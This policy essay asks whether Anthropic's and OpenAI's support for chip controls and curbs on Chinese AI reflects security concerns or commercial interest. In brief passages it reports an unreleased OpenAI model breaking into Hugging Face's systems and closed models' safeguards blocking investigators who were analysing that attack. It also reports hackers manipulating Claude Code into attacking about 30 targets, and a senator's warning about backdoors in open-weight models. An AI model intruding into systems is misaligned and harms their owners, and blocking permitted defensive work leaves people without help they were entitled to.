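Many Chinese AI companies would rather buy from Nvidia, so banning Nvidia's sales to them gives Huawei customers it couldn't have won by itself. Those customers fund Huawei's research and find the faults in its products. Their engineers also rewrite software that used to run only on Nvidia's chips, which gives them less reason to return to Nvidia. Eventually Huawei can sell a decent product in other countries, and Washington has nothing left to withhold. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang therefore argues that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure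 runs on American technology. He accepted that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than anyone else.

So far the evidence mostly favours the controls. If the estimates that Anthropic cited are right, Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's and falling further behind, so Huawei is not quickly becoming a substitute. Chinese labs also rent chips in Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if they could get enough good ones at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described developers in trouble as Washington restricted their access to chips and American labs clamped down on distillation.

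Selling China more chips might not have slowed Huawei much. The Chinese government resisted the H20 and H200 even after the United States had allowed both, which suggests that it wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does.

Huang could still be right about the long run, because controls might hold Chinese labs back for five years but leave Huawei stronger in fifteen. Whether to accept that risk depends on when dangerous systems arrive. Amodei expected them in 2026 or 2027, so on his view a delay of a few years covers the period that matters most. Huang told Axios that talk of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and someone who sees AI as a more ordinary technology will worry more about who supplies the world's data centres in 2040. People can hold either view honestly, so if chip controls backfire, that would show that Amodei was mistaken but not that he was insincere.

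### David Sacks and regulatory capture

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the Trump White House's "AI czar". On 14 October 2025 he replied on X to a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

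The economic argument behind this charge is reasonable. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, because a company must hire lawyers and testers however many customers it has. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026, so it would pay less than 0.02% of its revenue, while a small rival might have to close. A lab that gets such a rule passed by frightening legislators therefore gains from it even if the lab believes its own warnings.

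Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei published a statement on the company's work with the government, and Anthropic again asked for a single national standard (Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025)).

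Sacks's post was a complaint about state AI laws, though people often cite it in arguments about China. It bears on whether Anthropic is the kind of company that would use fear for profit, but it isn't evidence about why Anthropic wants chip controls.

Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, extended the charge to Chinese models in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He objected to calling Chinese open-weight models "tainted" by stolen intellectual property, because American companies had already built on them. Cursor and the startup Thinking Machines had both further trained an earlier Kimi model on their own data. If the government declared Kimi stolen, their products would be suspect too. Sacks said in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) that this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open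 source, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

In August the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies and favoured smaller ones. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most capable models. Sacks responded that a federal AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers faced no such delay. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sided with Amodei and noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates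 them heavily.

Amodei's exemptions answer the October charge well but the July charge less well. A threshold based on capability or training cost would exempt a small American startup like Cursor, but it could still cover Moonshot and Alibaba. Such startups build on those companies' free models and could lose access to them.

The administration was hardly consistent either. In the same week that Sacks accused Anthropic of fearing competition, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's technology and Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Sacks had argued against treating the models as tainted, so this is no proof of hypocrisy on his part, but it does mean that "the Trump administration" had no single view of Anthropic's motives. Sacks summed up the disagreement by writing that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas his own side thought it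 "too powerful to centralize". Yet in June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its two best models, including its own foreign employees, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, thought this would send foreign customers to Chinese models that were "good enough" and far cheaper. (Lo writes for the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, the maker of Qwen.)

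Sacks has a stake as well. Venture capitalists own shares in startups, and startups do better when good models are free.

### What a ban would cost startups

Open-source advocates had accused OpenAI of protectionism long before Kimi K3. Soon after Lehane sent OpenAI's proposals to the White House in March 2025, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, called them "neo-mercantilist", meaning they fused trade with state power. The group argued that OpenAI wanted to be a government-protected national champion, and that by alignment with democratic values the company meant "using our product". It also argued that OpenAI contradicted itself by including free and fair competition in its definition of "democratic AI" while asking the government to keep a competitor out.

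It also argued that OpenAI had confused DeepSeek's app with its downloadable model. It wrote that no major breach of American security attributed to China had ever depended on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. If officials accepted OpenAI's reasoning, they could also apply it to routers, laptops and cars.

The group's point about the app and the model is right, but other parts of its critique overreach. It read Lehane's list of possible security requirements as a call to ban Chinese models throughout the top tier of countries, which is more than he wrote. It stated flatly that DeepSeek was not state-subsidised, but gave no more evidence than Lehane had given for the opposite. The record of past breaches offers limited reassurance, because few American companies relied on Chinese AI models before 2025. Still, the group was not selling a model of its own. It had made the same argument against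 banning TikTok, so its position comes from a general dislike of such restrictions rather than a grudge against OpenAI.

On 22 July 2026, nearly 200 companies, including the privacy company Proton and the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Trump through a new group called the Little Tech Association. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models, and warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

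A startup can download Kimi K3, train it further on its own data and rent servers to run the result, at a price that competition between hosting companies keeps low. Under a ban on use, the startup would have to abandon its customised model. It could then pay Anthropic or OpenAI for every token, or start again with an American open-weight model, though the two House committees concede that none competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance.

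An imaginary company that earns $100,000 a month, spends $30,000 on Kimi K3 and has $50,000 of other costs makes a monthly profit of $20,000. If it switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs about twice as much, it would spend $60,000 on its model and lose $10,000 a month. It would also depend on a supplier that might be a competitor. Cursor and Anthropic, for example, both sell coding tools.

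Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure startup Particle, said that hundreds of companies would collapse immediately under a ban, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. That is a guess from an interested party, and some companies would presumably raise their prices or use smaller models instead. The association's argument about foreign competitors is stronger. A ban would bind only Americans, so a startup in Berlin or Singapore could keep using Kimi K3 while its American rival faced what the association called a "tax on intelligence" (quoted in IT之家, *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型*, 2026).

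A ban on Chinese models would also raise costs for large companies. DoorDash has said it will keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese models because they are much cheaper (Fortune, 2026). A ban would bring that work back to American labs.

Those who support restrictions on security grounds reply to the startups that the savings don't justify the risk. In a July 2026 letter, the office of Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, warned that Chinese developers might have built backdoors into open-weight models and that audits offer "limited assurances". Nobody can rule out such backdoors, but CAISI's published tests have reported none. Cotton's concern is strongest for companies that work for the government, and a narrower rule could cover those companies.

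The startups' warning is good evidence of who would gain from a general ban, but it isn't evidence that the labs asked for one. Amodei says Anthropic never has. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, gave this denial very little weight. His headline begins *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* and adds that the company just wants to ban everything that makes them good (Masnick, 2026). He also noted that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model.

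Masnick's complaint is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. If Chinese labs had fewer chips, could do less distillation and had to pass a safety test, their next models would be later and worse. American startups could still download those models but would no longer want them, so Anthropic could get most of the commercial benefit of a ban while opposing one. But this doesn't show that Anthropic's motive is commercial. A general who owned no shares in AI companies and wanted to keep strong AI from the Chinese army would support the same chip controls, with the same effect on startups.

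### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials treat the labs' requests as part of an American campaign to hold China back, though the Foreign Ministry usually responds in general terms. In September 2026, Amodei published another essay, which called for a global slowdown in AI and continued limits on chip sales to China. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

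The Commerce Ministry, which runs China's own export controls, has been more specific. On 27 July it accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and said that Washington, in alleging copying, ignored how close together Chinese and American labs release their models (Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)). On 9 September, after the three American security agencies published their advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, so the United States was applying a double standard to keep its monopoly in computing power and suppress competition (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

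Most of this criticism misses the American complaint. The objection is to Chinese labs taking model outputs in bulk, in breach of the seller's terms, rather than to distillation itself. An American company that distills an open-weight Chinese model usually has permission, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows it. The charge of a double standard is stronger against OpenAI, which trained its models on copyrighted works without asking and wants that to count legally as fair use.

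Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, but the timing casts doubt on the idea that Fable explains most of Kimi K3's ability. Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, as saying that nobody could produce a model of that quality so quickly by distillation alone. However, Fable had also been available before the government's June order, so Moonshot could have started earlier. The timing doesn't affect Anthropic's accusation from February, which concerned earlier Claude models.

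China's state media are blunter about the labs' motives than its ministries are. In China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), Li Yang wrote that Amodei's July post used security rhetoric to protect a "closed-source monopoly business model". Li cited figures showing that Chinese models handled more than half of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter. That figure probably exaggerates the threat to Anthropic, because OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, and big customers often buy directly from the labs.

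Li's best example is a security incident in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Investigators asked several closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, and the investigators finished it with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The safeguards on closed models can evidently block defenders as well as attackers. Li's defence of distillation is much weaker. He wrote that Washington had shown no public evidence that Chinese companies had illegally extracted model weights or data, but the main American accusation concerns the models' outputs.

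These newspapers belong to the Chinese state or the Communist Party, and both promote open models as a national success. People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) presented the startups' letter as a "vote of confidence" in China's open-source ecosystem. But according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, the founders asked for both "world-leading American open-weight models" and access to foreign ones.

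The Commerce Ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. It didn't specify them, but American officials take such threats seriously enough that in June they shelved plans to add DeepSeek to the Entity List. One possible reprisal, which Chinese officials have discussed, is barring Chinese labs from publishing their best models. American startups would then lose access to future Chinese models, much as they would under an American ban on using them, and many would buy from Anthropic and OpenAI instead.

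## Evidence that could separate the two motives

A lab's gain from a rule doesn't reveal its motive. Anthropic and OpenAI would profit if Beijing stopped Chinese labs from publishing their best models, but neither has asked for that.

### How much one act can show

An act is evidence about motive only if it is more likely under one motive than under the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab is equally likely to act mainly for security or mainly for profit. A security-minded lab would have a 90% chance of supporting chip controls. A profit-minded lab would have an 80% chance, because the controls slow its rivals and cost it nothing. Learning that the lab supports chip controls would then raise the probability of a security motive from 50% to only about 53%.

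Now suppose that the lab rejects a ban on use that would have made it money. A security-minded lab might do that with probability 0.8 and a profit-minded one with probability 0.3. Starting again from even odds, the probability of a security motive rises to about 73%. (The two observations together would give 75%, if they are independent.)

Most of that rise depends on the assumed 0.3 chance that a profit-minded lab would disown a ban. That chance would be higher if people were publicly accusing the lab of wanting a ban, or if the lab expected the ban to fail anyway. Raising it to 0.6 lowers the result to 57%. Amodei published his rejection on 27 July 2026, a week after Axios described the administration's deliberations and during a public row about Anthropic's motives, so the result should be closer to 57%. A private rejection by Anthropic a year earlier would be stronger evidence, but outsiders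 can't check whether there was one.

Motives can also be mixed. Anthropic's leaders can fear what the Chinese army would do with AI and also want their company to win. Looking at what a lab does when security and profit conflict is more useful than asking which motive it has, but the two rarely conflict in this dispute.

### Which measures fit the stated threat

| Measure | Effect on the stated threat | Effect on American labs' rivals |
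|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Limit the models China can build, including secret military ones | Slow every Chinese lab |
| Action against distillation | Makes it harder for Chinese labs to make up for scarce chips | Makes American models harder to copy and undercut |
| Ban on use | Keeps flawed models out of American companies, but doesn't stop China's army or criminals | Removes the cheapest competitors from the American market |
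| Mandatory safety tests | Could catch dangerous models before release, if China takes part | Delay all strong models, open ones probably most |

A ban on using Chinese models addresses the threat least well and most clearly benefits the labs. In a case Anthropic reported to investors, the company concluded in September 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 targets around the world. A ban on Chinese models would not have applied, because the hackers were using a closed American model.

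Chip controls are a good match for the threat from the Chinese state, and action against distillation is a fairly good one, since distillation is a way around the controls. In his July post, Amodei wanted government help against distillation because Anthropic often can't identify the accounts involved until they have extracted a great deal. That reason is plausible, but any company whose product was being copied could give it.

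Mandatory tests are harder to classify. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Amodei accepted that they would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. If Beijing refused and Washington tested only the models that Americans use, the tests would do little about the Chinese army but would still keep some Chinese models out of the American market.

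Chip controls can also help American labs by leaving more chips for them, whether or not they slow China. Factories can make only so many advanced chips, so one that Nvidia can't sell in China may go to an American data centre instead. In 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, proposed the GAIN AI Act to give American buyers priority. Before selling advanced chips to China or another embargoed country, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first and had no backlog of American orders. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its defence bill. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final law in December.

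The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers a right of first refusal on chips before they could be sold to China. Anthropic backed it too. An ordinary ban would be enough to keep chips from the Chinese army, so support for the act is better evidence of a commercial motive than support for chip controls in general. Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because the administration was loosening the controls and, with chips so scarce, a right of first refusal might have been the nearest thing to a ban that Congress would pass. Microsoft had complained about Biden's diffusion rule in early 2025, so its support is easier to explain by its need for chips than by security concerns.

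### What the labs gave up

On 5 September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling Claude to any company more than half owned by companies from China or other countries it doesn't serve. It had never officially sold Claude in China, but Chinese groups had used it through foreign subsidiaries. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and Amodei later wrote of "several hundred million". Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so a loss of $250 million would have been about 5% of it.

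Anthropic's decision to give up revenue by cutting off Chinese-owned customers is probably the best single piece of evidence that it means what it says about China. But the revenue figures come from Anthropic, which has published no breakdown. Anthropic also said at the time that these customers could use Claude to distill competing models, so part of the lost revenue came from potential rivals. A profit-minded lab might well have cut off ByteDance for that reason, but it would have had less reason to cut off a Chinese-owned games studio or shipping firm, which Anthropic's rule also covers.

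OpenAI's nearest equivalent was to start blocking traffic from China to its developer service in July 2024. It gave no figure for the lost revenue, so it's hard to know whether the decision cost much.

Anthropic has also risked offending an important business partner. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later, at Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A chief executive who cared only about money would presumably have chosen a milder comparison. However, Anthropic also trains its models on chips from Google and Amazon, so it depends less on Nvidia than many AI companies do, and the remark doesn't seem to have harmed it.

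Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was more expensive but has less to do with China. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The episode makes it harder to argue that Anthropic talks about national security simply to please Washington, but it doesn't show why the company wants China to have fewer chips.

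Anthropic didn't choose to lose business under the June 2026 order against its models, so the loss is almost no evidence about its motives, though people sometimes count it as another sacrifice. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the White House had flagged a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The resulting export controls took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks. *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...* (Seth, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, explained the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe. Anthropic's one voluntary act was to dispute the severity of the flaw, which it might have done either because it believed the flaw was less serious or because it wanted to protect its sales.

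A petition published on 28 July 2026 could cost the labs more, because it asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the frontier of automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Someone interested only in sales would be unlikely to want a way to slow their own product. But the petition didn't ask anyone to use the tools, and the signatories gave up nothing by signing it.

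### Before and after strong Chinese rivals

A lab that wants protection from competitors should push harder for restrictions as those competitors improve. In October 2024, when few American customers would have considered a Chinese model, Amodei published an essay calling for democracies to block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. DeepSeek released R1 three months later. The timing is modest evidence that security was also a motive, though he could have foreseen the competition.

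Anthropic's campaign against distillation grew along with the competition, but distillation seems to have grown over the same period too, so a lab with either motive would have complained more. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation in February 2026, then accused Alibaba in June and asked for better export controls on advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the request had improved the prospects of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to restrict foreign access to sensitive American technology through cloud services.

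OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. In March 2025 Lehane suggested security rules that could have kept Chinese models out of data centres across much of the democratic world. Sixteen months later, at a time when the best open-weight models were Chinese, OpenAI signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models.

That letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* identified them as those that would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI then signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Some accounts use a later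 list, which implies that both signed at the start. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

The signatories argued that open weights let small companies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, increase competition and give customers more control. They conceded that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, but thought it more dangerous to concentrate advanced AI in a few closed models that might fail or be breached. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

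The letter's signatories called distillation a widely used technique and warned policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. But they accepted, in the version of the letter on Microsoft's website, that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns, and they recommended "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei endorsed that remedy. OpenAI could therefore sign without withdrawing its accusations against DeepSeek.

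The company could also sign the letter without formally withdrawing what it asked for in 2025, because, as Shepard noted, the letter doesn't mention China. But the change of emphasis is large, and security doesn't explain it well. Chinese models were much better at hacking in July 2026 than in March 2025, so a company that had wanted limits because of the danger should have wanted them more by then.

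But OpenAI's commercial position had changed. In August 2025 it released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that without them the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models. In the same interview, he doubted that chip controls would work. By July 2026 OpenAI had an open product to promote, and its partners Microsoft and Nvidia were leading the campaign for the letter. Staying out would also have exposed OpenAI to the kind of abuse Anthropic was getting.

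This doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere in 2025. The signature is some evidence against the accusation that OpenAI wants a ban, since a ban would bring it customers. But the evidence is weak because OpenAI signed late and under pressure. The company seems to adjust its China policy as the politics change.

### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Other technology companies have different things to sell, which makes them a useful comparison.

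Microsoft rents out computing power, so it wants plenty of chips, as many countries as possible to build data centres in, and popular models to host. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to drop the diffusion rule's caps on middle-tier countries. Microsoft put DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud service within days of the model's release, but in May Smith told senators that employees weren't allowed to use DeepSeek's app. Hosting the model while banning the app makes sense on security grounds, since only the app sends data to China, but it also suits a cloud business. Microsoft also supported the GAIN AI Act and the open-weights letter, and almost none of these positions would hurt its sales.

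Google's closed Gemini models compete directly with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but Google also runs a large cloud business, designs its own AI chips and publishes smaller open models. In its 2025 submission to the White House, it warned that export rules should not put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, according to Just Security. If protecting closed models were its priority, it should have sounded more like OpenAI, though both companies asked for federal protection from state AI laws. Google's late signature on the letter is as hard to interpret as OpenAI's.

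Meta had built its AI strategy on open weights, and makes money from advertising rather than from selling access to models. In a July 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal files that fit on a thumb drive. He has a point about espionage, but Amodei concluded from the same threat that labs needed better security, and each man's conclusion suited his company.

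This comparison is a reason to be more cynical about the whole industry, because all three companies said the national interest required policies that roughly matched what they were selling. Anthropic sells only closed models, and most of its positions fit that pattern too.

Anthropic's 2025 submission was less self-serving than OpenAI's, but it included some requests that would help its business. Anthropic wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and a stronger government institute to test models for national security risks. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and for an audit of every government task involving text, images, audio or video that AI could help with, which would be useful to a company that sells AI to governments.

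Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign the letter, which left it alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google still share. Signing would have committed it to nothing and spared it a good deal of criticism. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a strong model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The refusal suggests that he believes what he says about misuse. It is much weaker evidence about his motives on China, because an American open-weight model would worry him for the same reason.

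### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe its commercial interests in unusual detail when it filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious business risk out of this filing, called an S-1.

*The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises Anthropic's disclosures about China. The company warned that outsiders' attempts to distill its models could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper ones. It also warned that copies might lack its safety controls and that distillation could raise national security concerns. Both motives appear in the same passage. Because the law requires companies to disclose commercial risks, including them doesn't show that Anthropic cares more about those risks than about security. It does show that the company had noticed how much it would gain from a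 crackdown.

Anthropic's customers and investors already saw the threat from cheaper models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an early Anthropic investor said companies were realizing how much they were spending on Claude. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were as good.

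Other disclosures count against the simple commercial explanation. Anthropic supports regulation even though it told investors that strict rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated countries move faster, which is close to what Sacks says about its proposals. It also warned that new rules against serving customers linked to China would shrink its market, and that restrictions on chip exports had already affected the global distribution of chips and could change what it pays for computing power. Those costs might fall if a shortage in China left more chips for Anthropic, or rise if Beijing retaliated against the supply chain.

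Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The founders' company gets 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so new shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to pursue Chinese revenue or to lobby for a ban. This structure allows Amodei and his co-founders to put security ahead of profit, but it doesn't show that they do.

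### Records that would tell more

American companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. The reports list bills and the agencies that lobbyists contacted, but a company doesn't have to disclose which side it took or what wording it wanted. An entry for "open-weight AI models" could mean that a lab asked for a ban or argued against one.

Draft bills would be more useful, especially with the edits that each company suggested. A lab that wanted safety tests for security reasons would not need a clause that exempted closed models, or one that covered Chinese models too weak to be dangerous. The proposals that, according to Axios's anonymous sources, leading labs or their allies kept bringing to the administration would also help. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote one that asked for a ban, it would outweigh most of the evidence above.

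Internal messages would be better still, particularly those from before anyone had accused the labs of protectionism, because they can reveal motives that public statements leave out. For example, OpenAI had publicly presented openness as a matter of principle, but in a 2016 email its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing all its research was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. OpenAI published the email in 2024 while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk.
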